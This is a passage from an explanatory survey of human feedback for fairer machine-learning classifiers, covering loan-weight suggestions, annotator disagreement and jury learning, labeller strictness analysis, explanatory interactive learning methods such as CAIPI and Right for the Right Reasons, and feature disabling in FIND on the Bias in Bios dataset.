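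Of the 388 users, 230 suggested new weights. When the researchers combined these suggestions, the ratio rose to 0.814, just above the pass mark. But when they built a separate model from each person's suggestions, exactly half of the 230 models improved the ratio and half worsened it. The ratio averaged 0.91 in the models that improved it, a gain of about 0.19, and 0.63 in the rest, a loss of about 0.09. The improvement from combining the suggestions therefore doesn't mean that most people's suggestions helped.

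It also provides little evidence about future applicants. The researchers averaged the suggested weights separately for each application and used those averages to decide the same application again. If nobody had suggested a change to an application, they kept the original weights. This shows that users could repair the decisions they reviewed, but a bank needs one set of weights that also works for applicants no user has reviewed.

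Users who improved the ratio differed from those who worsened it in the weights they gave to features such as credit risk and type of loan, not in how they treated nationality. The fairer ratio may have been a by-product of people's views about sensible lending. 26% of users said they judged fairness by whether the applicant could afford the loan.

Users' "unfair" marks in this study followed the same pattern, with 57.6% on loans to citizens and only 14.4% on rejections of foreigners. If a developer flipped all these labels, as in the method of Taka and colleagues, refusing the disputed loans to citizens would alone raise the parity ratio, without giving loans to any more foreigners.

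Nakao and colleagues also looked for cultural differences, using published national scores for traits such as discomfort with uncertainty. Users from countries that score high on this trait marked an average of 7.4 decisions as unfair, compared with 4.5 for other users. But the scores describe countries, not individuals, nearly nine in ten users came from Europe, and the researchers made many such comparisons. The finding is therefore not yet a reliable guide to who will object to which decisions, though it is a reason to recruit more widely.

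### Can users tell whether their feedback helped?

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) gives developers good reason not to rely on users' judgments of whether a system has improved. Its three experiments did not concern fairness, but they all used a system that never learned anything and was right 80% of the time throughout, so any change users perceived was imagined.

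In the first experiment, 107 people checked software that marked faces in photographs. Some only reported whether each result was right, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew the boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed. Telling people that the software was learning from them made no measurable difference. According to the paper's summary, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. Both effects appeared in an earlier version of this experiment, but neither was statistically significant in this one.

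The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could correct the list of words shown as the reasons for the software's choices. Which words belong on that list is more a matter of opinion than the position of a face. Feedback had no measurable effect on trust in these two experiments. All the groups, including the people who gave no feedback, thought the software was becoming more accurate.

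Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember obvious mistakes better after correcting them, but gradually accept the system's reasoning on matters of opinion. The second possibility is a concern for fairness, since users might stop objecting to a biased classifier simply because they have grown used to it.

### Comments that deserve the same treatment

Researchers can ask which cases deserve the same decision instead of whether a decision is unfair. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, did this for a classifier that detects toxic comments. Their software rewrote real online comments to mention a different group of people. Some rewrites replaced words from a list, and others came from language models, including GPT-3.

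A fair classifier should normally give both versions of a comment the same label. One exception is a pair that calls a film "so old" in one version and "so gay" in the other, because the first is harmless but the second uses the word as an insult. The researchers could not identify such exceptions with a word list, so they asked workers on Mechanical Turk which pairs deserved equal treatment. They then used 5,490 judged pairs to train a second classifier to judge the rest. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of pair) was only 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

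They then used the pairs that this second classifier approved to retrain the toxicity classifier. For each pair, the training program added the penalty

λ × ‖l(s) − l(s′)‖

to the usual measure of error. Here l(s) and l(s′) are the classifier's scores for the two versions, and λ sets how much equal treatment matters compared with accuracy.

Without the penalty, the toxicity classifier gave both comments the same label in 82.1% of the test pairs that people thought should be treated alike. With the penalty, this rose to 97.4%, while balanced accuracy fell modestly, from 88.2% to 85.9%. The human judgements contributed little to this large gain. Training on all the rewritten pairs, without any human filter, gave 96.5%, and the difference is within the margin of error. People had approved nearly four in five of the pairs, so the filter had few bad ones to remove. Human review is most useful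 when the automatic suggestions are poor. When the researchers deliberately mixed in 10,000 unsuitable pairs, filtering raised the average balanced accuracy from 71.1% to 79.3%.

The study also shows how a majority vote hides dissent. In one part, nine workers judged each of 720 pairs. About 15% of the individual answers went against equal treatment, but the majority went against it for only about 4% of the pairs.

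### Who finds a post offensive?

Overruling dissenters may do harm if their disagreement reflects more than carelessness. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that some disagreement follows people's beliefs. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard measure of racist beliefs.

Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. People who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, where 0 means no connection and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring the correlation shows that beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings. Participants' race made much less difference. On average, Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants 3.59.

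Another five posts were harmless but written in African American English. People with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white participants did not differ measurably in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

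A team that recruits annotators only by race may miss the differences that matter most. Sap and colleagues recommend that researchers collect and publish annotators' attitudes along with their labels.

They also compared their participants' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On posts with anti-Black content, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. This suggests that the software's scores reflected the first group's views more than the second's. But the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this analysis a pilot.

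### One comment, several verdicts

The method of settling disagreement can matter a lot. For example, suppose a comment mocks a minority that makes up 15% of the population, and 80% of the minority's members find it offensive, compared with 30% of everyone else.

| Who decides | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority of the whole population | 37.5% find it offensive, so it stays up |
| Majority of five random annotators | 28% chance that it comes down |
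| Any one of five random annotators | 90% chance that it comes down |
| Majority of the minority's members | 80% find it offensive, so it comes down |
| Twelve people, half of them from the minority | 6.6 votes against it on average, so it usually comes down |

Majority vote is simple to apply, requires no personal information about the annotators and cancels out careless mistakes. It suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a photograph shows a frog. When annotators disagree about whether language is offensive, it turns their difference of opinion into a label that looks like a fact. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which a classifier of toxic comments scored 0.95 against the majority's labels, where guessing would score 0.5. The score fell to 0.73 when the researchers also counted the other annotators' labels.

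Dorner and colleagues mention letting a single objection decide. That makes sense where ignoring a justified complaint is much worse than acting on an unjustified one, but it also lets one careless or malicious annotator determine the label.

Training a separate classifier for each group avoids the need for a common verdict. A forum for gay and transgender people, for example, might reasonably prefer a classifier trained on its own members' judgements. But someone has to collect enough labels from each group, and the members of a group can disagree among themselves as much as with outsiders. Readers can each filter their own feeds differently, but separate standards are impractical when several groups must live with one decision, such as a bank's answer to an applicant.

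Gordon and colleagues proposed a compromise they call jury learning. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury of, say, 12 people. It might have six women and six men, or include four members of whichever group a news article concerns. A model then predicts how individual annotators with those characteristics would rate a new comment.

The model works much like software that predicts which films a customer will enjoy. It predicts an annotator's rating from the comment, the groups the annotator belongs to, and the annotator's earlier ratings. The researchers trained it on 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators on a scale from 0 to 4. For each new comment, the program fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result, along with the share of juries that would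 have decided otherwise. In the invented example, about 53% of the juries would reach the seven votes needed to remove the comment, so the case is close. The program can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, non-white people had 2.9 times as many seats as in the dataset's default juries, and non-binary people had 31.5 times as many. These juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts one rating for everybody.

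The 14% figure shows that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new decisions are better, since the method assumes there is no single right answer. The jurors also never see the comment, because a model predicts their ratings. In this dataset a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, so a prediction error of 0.62 can easily change a juror's vote. Averaging over many juries helps if such errors are random, but does little if the model misjudges a whole group. The developer still chooses who is on the jury, though other people can see and dispute that choice, which is an advantage over majority vote.

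### Checking labellers against an expert

Expert review suits cases where a team has a written rule and wants to know whether its labellers apply it evenly. *Fairness On The Ground*, by Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), describes how their team at Facebook checked this. For some posts, an expert in the company's rules also decided whether the post broke them, and the team treated that decision as correct.

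Comparing error rates between groups can mislead, because the rates depend on how many easy-to-judge posts each group writes. A group that often posts "Happy birthday!", which nobody removes, will have a low rate of wrongful removals even if labellers are harsh on its borderline posts. The team therefore uses signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to estimate how strict the labellers are.

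The theory assumes that a labeller forms an impression of how bad a post is and removes it if the impression exceeds a cut-off, t. The impressions of harmless posts form a bell curve around 0, and those of harmful posts form an equally wide one around a higher value, d. The two error rates then reveal both numbers:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − share of harmless posts removed)

d = t − Φ⁻¹(share of harmful posts missed)

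Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the standard bell curve into a position on it. If p is the share of posts that break the rule, the labellers act as if missing a harmful post were

c = (1 − p)/p × exp(d²/2 − t × d)

times as bad as removing a harmless one. This means that they remove a post once the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1/(1 + c). The invented figures below show how the method can expose a double standard.

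| | Group A's posts | Group B's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless posts removed | 5% | 10% |
| Harmful posts missed | 20% | 12% |
| c | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Chance of harm at which labellers remove a post | 23% | 11% |

The labellers tell harmful posts from harmless ones about equally well in both groups (d is about 2.5 for each), but they need only half as much evidence to remove a post from group B. If the company thinks mistakes are equally serious for both groups, it should retrain the labellers or clarify their instructions.

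Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives wrong answers if posts fall into three clusters (obviously fine, obviously harmful and truly unclear), and online posts may well do so. Expert review also tests only whether labellers follow the rule. If the rule treats ordinary words in a dialect as abuse, an expert who applies it faithfully will confirm the bias. The team therefore considers separately whether the policy and the product are fair.

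### Are users too biased to judge bias?

One objection to this is that users bring their own prejudices. The loan studies give it some support, since many users worsened the parity ratios and some wanted marital status to count for more. Nakao and colleagues reply that excluding users leaves the decision to "a cadre of ML experts and data scientists". They want users to have a say without being the only judges.

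The reply is strong because a fixed formula for fairness also reflects somebody's view of what matters. Bakalar and colleagues imagine a cancer clinic whose doctors think that missing a cancer is four times as bad as giving unnecessary chemotherapy. The doctors do the least harm if they treat every patient, man or woman, whose risk is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This rule misses 43% of the men's cancers and 22% of the women's, because more of the men who have cancer are in the low-risk categories. To equalise these rates, the doctors would have to treat some men below the 20% threshold or turn away some women above it. By the doctors' own valuation, at least one group would be worse off and neither would gain. A person might still prefer equal rates, but would have to make that choice on moral grounds, not by calculation.

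The same is true of online harassment. If one group posts more of it, the company usually has to be more lenient with that group to equalize error rates. That leniency amounts to treating the group's harassment as less harmful.

None of this shows that users choose better than experts. Anyone can read a formula, dispute it and check whether a model satisfies it, whereas the marks of 66 people combine several unstated standards. Taka and colleagues warn that a hostile user could deliberately make a model less fair, but they also point out that developers need a measure of fairness to recognise bad feedback, and whoever picks the measure decides whose marks count. They suggest letting users specify which measure and which features they are trying to improve. A developer could then distinguish a user who rejects the official measure from one who accepts it and made a mistake.

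## How can people correct a classifier's reasons?

The loan classifier of Nakao and colleagues had one visible weight for each feature, so users could adjust its reasons directly. A neural network that classifies photographs has millions of weights, and nobody can tell what any one of them stands for. To correct such a model, people need another way to see what its answers depend on.

Correcting labels won't fix a classifier's reasons, because a label can be right even when the reason for it is wrong, as with ImageNet's pictures of Bahamians in costume. Suppose most of the women in a set of training photographs are in kitchens and most of the men are on sports fields. A classifier trained to recognise a person's sex can label most of these photographs correctly from the background alone, but it will probably mistake a man in a kitchen for a woman.

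*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a real model for deciding which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of returning to hospital. Patients with asthma did return less often in the records, but only because hospitals had given them better care from the start. Using the model to decide who gets that care would have put them in danger.

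A program can also learn more from a reason than from a label alone. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, study a teacher who corrects "zebra" to "horse" and adds that this animal has no stripes. They construct a problem in which a program that gets only the correct labels can make any number of mistakes, but one that also gets a distinguishing feature with each correction makes at most one. This assumes that the teacher never errs. They prove that if the teacher can err, no method can guarantee in general that the program will eventually do about as well as the best available rule.

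### What an attribution map shows

An attribution map highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to a prediction. Grad-CAM is a common way to make one for photographs. An image network turns a photograph into a stack of coarse grids, each recording where a certain pattern, such as fur or a straight edge, occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the predicted category would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly. It then adds up the grids, weighted by these amounts, and discards negative values. The result is stretched over the photograph as a heat map.

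LIME, another popular method, works with any classifier. It hides random parts of the input, such as words in a comment, and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these results and gives the parts with the largest weights as the explanation.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used Grad-CAM to check a network that performed suspiciously well. It classified discs of sugar beet leaf as healthy or diseased with 99% accuracy, although some of the infected discs had no visible symptoms. The Grad-CAM maps showed that the network recognised infected leaves by the nutrient gel under them, which reflected light differently from the gel under healthy leaves.

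A map of the image regions a network relies on doesn't show which features it uses there. If the map highlights a woman's body, the network may be using her face, her hair or her dress.

### CAIPI: varying the irrelevant parts

In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects the model's reasons as well as its answers while it trains. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced the idea and a method called CAIPI, which uses LIME. Each round of CAIPI has five steps.

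1. The program trains a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It picks an unlabelled example, usually one the classifier is unsure about, and shows a person the prediction and the explanation.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that part.
4. The program makes copies of the example in which the marked part is different, for example filled with random values, and gives every copy the same label.
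5. It adds the example and the copies to the training set and retrains.

For example, a photograph of a woman in a kitchen becomes several photographs of the same woman against altered backgrounds, all labelled "woman". The kitchen is then a weaker predictor of the label, so relying on it helps the classifier less.

Teso and Kersting tested corrections on 70,000 small pictures of clothing, each with a grey square added to a corner. The square's shade revealed the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained on the uncorrected pictures classified 48% of the test set correctly. Adding one copy of each training picture with the square changed raised this to 82%, and adding three copies raised it to 85%. The corrections came from a simulated user who marked every square perfectly, which real people would not do.

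### Right for the Right Reasons: penalising the irrelevant parts

Ross and colleagues had earlier proposed changing the training objective instead of the data. A person marks the irrelevant features, and the program looks for the parameters that minimise

L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual measure of error, summed over all examples n and categories k. yₙₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to category k. The term is small when the correct categories get high probabilities.

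The middle term is the penalty for wrong reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked feature j of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how fast the model's log probabilities change when that feature changes slightly. The penalty is zero if the model ignores the marked features.

The last term keeps the parameters θᵢ small, a standard precaution against fitting chance patterns in the data. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

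As an example of the penalty, a photograph of a woman can be reduced to two numbers, 0.39 for the person and 0.5 for the background. A simple classifier multiplies these by weights of 1 and 2 and adds the results to get 1.39. The logistic function turns this into a probability p of 0.8 for "woman". For a two-category classifier of this kind, the derivative for each number is its weight times (1 − 2p).

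| | Person | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 |
| Derivative | 1 × (1 − 1.6) = −0.6 | 2 × (1 − 1.6) = −1.2 |
| Marked as irrelevant (A) | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty before λ₁ | 0 | (−1.2)² = 1.44 |

The ordinary error is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the two terms are of similar size, which here makes λ₁ about 0.15. If training then halves the weight on the background and raises the weight on the person so that p stays at 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.36, a quarter of what it was. Accuracy on records held back from training, which developers usually use to choose a setting like λ₁, is a poor guide here because those records contain the same shortcut.

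When the classifier gives both classes equal probability (p = 0.5), (1 − 2p) is zero, so the formula applies no penalty for that photograph, however much the classifier relies on the background.

Ross and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a grey square in the corner whose shade depended on the digit. When the shades were random, the network was right only 55% of the time. Penalising it for relying on the squares raised its accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on ordinary digits. For cases where nobody knows the right reason, they suggest training a model, marking whatever it relied on as irrelevant, and training another. After a few rounds, an expert can choose among models that are similarly accurate for different reasons.

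For the sugar beet leaves, a biologist decided that everything outside the leaf was irrelevant. Retraining with the penalty lowered accuracy from 99% to 95%. Schramowski and colleagues then replaced the background of every test image with an average colour. The original network's accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected one was right 82% of the time. The gap was much smaller with another replacement colour, 81% against 87%. The penalty failed on a second network, trained on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, which kept using the background at every setting the researchers tried.

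### A test on photographs of men and women

These methods were designed for shortcuts of any kind. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) examined whether these methods also make a classifier fairer. They chose 1,830 photographs from MS COCO, a public collection with every object already outlined. Each photograph had one person in the foreground, and the lead researcher labelled half of the photographs male and half female.

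Instead of collecting feedback from users, the experiment used the outline of the person in each photograph and treated everything outside it as irrelevant. The uncorrected network classified 74.58% of the test photographs correctly, and 53.8% of its errors were on women. About three quarters of the highlighting in its attribution maps fell on the background.

The researchers tried 22 variants, using CAIPI, the penalty of Ross and colleagues, or both. They varied the number of copies and which photographs to correct, either those the network classified with low confidence or those it classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. The table shows some of the results. The two columns on misclassified people follow from the accuracy and the split of the errors.

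| Correction | Accuracy | Women's share of errors | Misclassified women, % of test images | Misclassified men, % of test images | Highlighting on background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.58% | 53.8% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 74% |
| CAIPI, confident photographs, 5 copies | 66.10% | 52.0% | 17.6% | 16.3% | 58% |
| CAIPI, unsure photographs, 1 copy | 75.42% | 52.8% | 13.0% | 11.6% | 70% |
| CAIPI, unsure photographs, 5 copies | 71.19% | 48.7% | 14.0% | 14.8% | 82% |
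| Penalty, confident photographs | 72.35% | 53.0% | 14.7% | 13.0% | 64% |
| Both, confident photographs, 1 copy | 74.85% | 53.2% | 13.4% | 11.8% | 54% |

Satriani and colleagues give the second row as an example of improved fairness, because women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But the network misclassified more women, 17.6% of all test images instead of 13.7%. Women's share of the errors fell only because errors on men rose even faster, which does not help the women it misclassified.

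Two variants did better. CAIPI with one copy of each photograph the classifier was unsure about made slightly fewer errors on both sexes. Combining the two methods kept accuracy at 74.85% and moved much of the highlighting from the background to the person. However, the split of errors between the sexes barely improved in any row. The paper describes a test set of 257 photographs, so a change from 53.8% to 52.0% is one or two errors and could easily be chance.

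Networks that relied more on the person in the photograph did not always treat the sexes more equally. The variant with the most even split between the sexes, CAIPI with five copies of each photograph the network was unsure about, had the most highlighting on the background. The outlines of people also include their clothes, so a network that classified people by their skirts would have counted as having the right reasons.

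The penalty worked slightly better on photographs with confident predictions than on those with uncertain ones, perhaps partly because its formula makes it almost zero when a prediction is uncertain.

The corrected networks may have lost some accuracy because they stopped using a shortcut that also worked on the test photographs. The sugar beet network also lost accuracy on the original images, and its advantage appeared only on new backgrounds. Satriani and colleagues did not report a test with new backgrounds.

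### FairCaipi: asking whether a reason is unfair

*FairCaipi* (Heidrich, Slany and colleagues, 2023) adapts CAIPI so that people judge whether a reason is unfair rather than whether it is relevant. In its loan example, a reason is unfair if being a woman counts towards a rejection or being a man counts towards an approval. When someone marks a reason as unfair, the program adds a copy of the applicant to the training data, with the sex switched and the decision unchanged, and retrains the classifier. It finds the reasons with SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by comparing predictions with and without that feature, across many combinations of the other features.

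The researchers tested FairCaipi on 1,000 German loan records, with a program in place of the user. They trained a classifier on 550 records and ran 100 rounds of review, each on one new record. The program corrected about 35 labels and 30 explanations. The table compares the result with reweighing, an automatic method that gives some training records more weight so that men and women have equal rates of good labels.

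| | No correction | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in rejection rates | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.124 |
| Average odds difference | 0.157 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

FairCaipi improved every measure, which is rare, but the evidence is thin. The test set of 300 people should contain about 60 creditworthy women, so changing the decision on one woman's loan would shift equal opportunity by about as much as FairCaipi did. FairCaipi also added the 100 reviewed records, with correct labels, to its training data. The experiment didn't include a classifier trained with those records but without the switched copies, so it is unclear how much the corrected reasons contributed.

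Heidrich and colleagues expect their method to fail when a classifier relies on proxies for sex, because sex itself may then not appear in the explanation. They suggest showing users how the features influence one another.

### D-BIAS: deleting a causal link

Ghai and Mueller (2022) had already built something similar, a tool called *D-BIAS* that draws a network of the features in a dataset, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A person first corrects any wrong arrows. In census data on incomes, for instance, the tool drew an arrow from marital status to gender. The person then traces the paths from a protected attribute to the outcome and decides which are unfair.

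Some paths may be fair. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and only 30% of the women. The main reason, which a single figure for the gap would not have shown, was that women had applied to more competitive departments. After allowing for this, researchers found a small bias in women's favour.

In the income data, Ghai and Mueller found four paths from gender to income. They kept the arrow from working hours to income, since they thought it fair that longer hours bring more pay. They deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employer and working hours. When someone deletes an arrow, the tool recalculates every feature that depends on it. For working hours, the formula is

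hours = α × β × gender + (1 − α) × β × r + the contributions of other causes

where β is the strength of the arrow and r is a random number with the same average and spread as gender. For an untouched arrow, α is 1. Deleting it sets α to 0, so a random draw replaces the person's real gender, and values in between weaken the arrow. The tool then rescales the results so that average hours stay the same.

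In the rewritten data, 21% of women earned more than $50,000, up from 12%, and the gap between men and women shrank from 19 percentage points to 6. But a classifier trained on the new data was considerably less accurate at predicting people's real incomes, at 75%, than one trained on the original data without the gender column, at 82%. Since only about a quarter of the people earned more than $50,000, guessing that nobody did would also be about 75% accurate, although the classifier did identify some high earners.

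Results varied on two other datasets. On invented hiring records, the gap fell from 11.1 points to 1.7 with no loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, a set of records about reoffending, the gap between racial groups fell only from 12.1 points to 11.1, but the difference in how often the classifier missed positive cases fell from 23.1 points to 0.7. Ghai and Mueller say that a gap can remain if the data omit a proxy or if the tool's simple formulas fit the data badly.

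The rewritten file no longer describes real people. A woman who earned $40,000 may appear in it with more than $50,000, as an estimate of what she would have earned without the deleted influences. That estimate is only as good as the arrows, and it also depends on who edits them. Ghai and Mueller cut the share of women with high incomes to 1% by doubling the strength of two arrows. The tool logs such changes, so an employer could at least find out who made them.

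Ten people, mostly computer science students, tried D-BIAS and completed all the tasks. They trusted it more than an automatic tool with the same results and felt more responsible for the outcome, but found it harder to use.

### InterFair: correcting one prediction in words

Retraining takes time, and many users can't draw a causal network. *INTERFAIR* (Majumder, He and McAuley, 2022) lets people correct a single prediction by typing a sentence, without changing the model's parameters. The model predicts a person's profession from a short biography. It gives each word one score for how much the word helps identify the profession and another for how much it reveals the person's gender.

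A user might write "Angela Lindvall is a woman's name". GPT-3 translates this into instructions to raise the gender scores of those words. The system then reduces the words' influence on the prediction and guesses the profession again. In a pilot study, people with no technical background preferred writing sentences to adjusting word scores one by one, because they couldn't see how changing a score would reduce bias. GPT-3 translated about 72% of test sentences correctly.

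Ten people worked through 500 biographies, giving feedback on a model that predicted each subject's profession. To measure bias, the researchers had a separate program guess each subject's gender from the words the model used. The program's F1 score was 0.98 on the full text and 0.38 on the words the model chose by itself. When participants had to keep the predicted profession, their feedback lowered the score to 0.30. When they could also change a profession that looked wrong, the score was 0.33, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 85.2%.

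The higher accuracy is that of the model and its users together, because the researchers measured it on biographies the users had already read. InterFair does not store feedback, so the model would be no better on the next biography. Users have to correct the same mistake every time they see it, but a malicious user can't make the model worse for anyone else.

### Does the explanation show what the model uses?

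People won't know to correct a model's reliance on a feature if the explanation leaves that feature out. Ross and colleagues showed that this can happen with a network trained on records that combined measurements of tumours with irrelevant measurements of flowers. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the network was using them. But LIME identified only one important feature, and it came from the tumour data. LIME can also give different explanations for the same prediction because it hides parts of the input at random, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts that came up most often.

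Derivatives have the opposite weakness, because they are exact only for very small changes. Suppose a loan classifier codes men as 0 and women as 1, and its score is flat near both values but drops steeply between them. The derivative is zero for every applicant, so the penalty is also zero, but switching an applicant's sex changes the decision. CAIPI's copies would reveal this dependence on sex because they replace the feature's value rather than changing it slightly.

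Training a model to produce better explanations makes the explanations less useful as evidence. Satriani and colleagues judged the penalty's success with the same kind of map they had used in training. Less highlighting on the background could mean that the network had stopped using the background, or only that the map no longer showed this use. Their results for CAIPI alone are more convincing on this point because that method changes the photographs rather than the map.

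Explanations can raise or lower people's trust in a classifier. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same series of predictions three times. With no explanations, 35% believed the system had learned the right rule. The share rose to 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels, and fell to 12% when they did not. Schramowski and colleagues ran a similar study with 106 people, who also lost trust in accurate predictions when the explanations were wrong. A correction that improves only the explanations could therefore win people's trust without making the model fairer.

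One solution is to build a model that can use only the evidence it shows people. InterFair's model, for example, predicts a person's profession from the highlighted words alone. But a word that seems neutral may still reveal the person's gender.

The best evidence that these corrections work comes from altering the images rather than from explanations. When the background was replaced, the original sugar beet network did no better than guessing, but the corrected one did. Randomising the grey squares similarly reduced the accuracy of the uncorrected clothing network. The shortcut that the maps showed in the leaf images was evidently real, and the correction had made the network rely on it less. But gel and grey squares have clear edges, and a researcher can replace them without changing anything relevant. It is much harder to replace everything in a loan record that hints at an applicant's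 sex, and none of these experiments has shown that people can correct that kind of bias by marking reasons one at a time.

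## Can people switch off biased features inside a classifier?

Correcting a classifier's reasons one example at a time is slow, and a person may never see the examples that would reveal a bias. A person can instead inspect the network's internal features, the list of numbers that a neural text classifier computes from its input. A final layer weighs these features to choose a category. If a program can show what each feature responds to, a person can judge whether it is relevant to the task and switch it off if it isn't, which affects every later prediction.

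### Thirty word clouds

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) tried this in *FIND* on small convolutional networks, which slide short filters along a text. Each network had 30 filters, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. A filter scores every phrase of its length and passes on only the highest score, which becomes one feature.

FIND collects the phrases that each feature picked out of the training texts and draws them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher scores. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Ten workers on Mechanical Turk look at each cloud and choose the category it suggests, or answer that it could be either. If the majority's choice differs from the category the network uses the feature for, FIND disables the feature.

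The final layer then calculates the probabilities of the categories as

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

The vector f holds the 30 feature values, W holds the weight of each feature for each category, and b holds a constant for each category. Softmax turns each category's total into a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Q is a mask of the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The mask starts as all ones, and disabling a feature sets its column to zeros. For example, disabling a feature with value 3 and weight 0.5 for "nurse" removes the 1.5 it added to that category's total. The program then retrains W and b on the original data without changing the mask or the filters.

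The researchers first tested whether people can judge features from word clouds. They trained networks on 500 restaurant reviews and ranked the features by the workers' ratings. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered the F1 score from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst raised it slightly, to 0.743. The ratings were less reliable for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Disabling the middle ten features in these networks hurt performance more than disabling the top ten, probably because the word clouds did not show what those features did.

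### Surgeons and nurses

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran their bias test on Bias in Bios, a dataset that most later work on switching off features also uses. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. A classifier must predict the job from the rest of the biography.

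De-Arteaga and her colleagues found that deleting first names and pronouns narrowed the gaps between the sexes but did not close them. Their classifiers still tended to recognise women best in occupations that employ mostly women. The correlation between how well the classifiers recognised women in an occupation and the share of women in it was at least 0.71 after the deletions, compared with at least 0.82 before. The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their sex.

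FIND's networks classified people only as surgeons or nurses. A false positive was a surgeon classified as a nurse, and a false negative was a nurse classified as a surgeon. For each kind of error, the researchers compared the overall rate with the rates for men and for women, then added the sizes of the two differences to get the gap. If a network classified 5% of all surgeons as nurses, but 2% of male surgeons and 20% of female surgeons, the gap would be 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18.

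| | Original | Crowd's votes | One annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon or nurse** | | | |
| Features disabled (average of three networks) | 0 | 11.3 | 12 |
| False positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| False negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| F1 score | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| **Abusive or not** | | | |
| Features disabled (average of three networks) | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| False positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
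| False negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| F1 score | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

Disabling features by crowd vote narrowed both gaps between male and female surgeons and nurses, and accuracy fell only slightly. But the workers had kept features that respond to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", because these phrases also point to the right job. The researchers then asked one annotator to review the clouds again and disable every feature whose main phrases mentioned gender, whatever else they mentioned. The annotator disabled only slightly more features than the crowd had, but the gaps shrank much further.

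### Why the crowd made abuse detection more biased

The second half of the table concerns tweets that earlier researchers had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Classifiers trained on these labels tend to misclassify harmless tweets about women as abusive. Here the crowd's votes raised the false positive gap from 0.232 to 0.303. The gaps also grew when the researchers tested the networks on Wikipedia comments.

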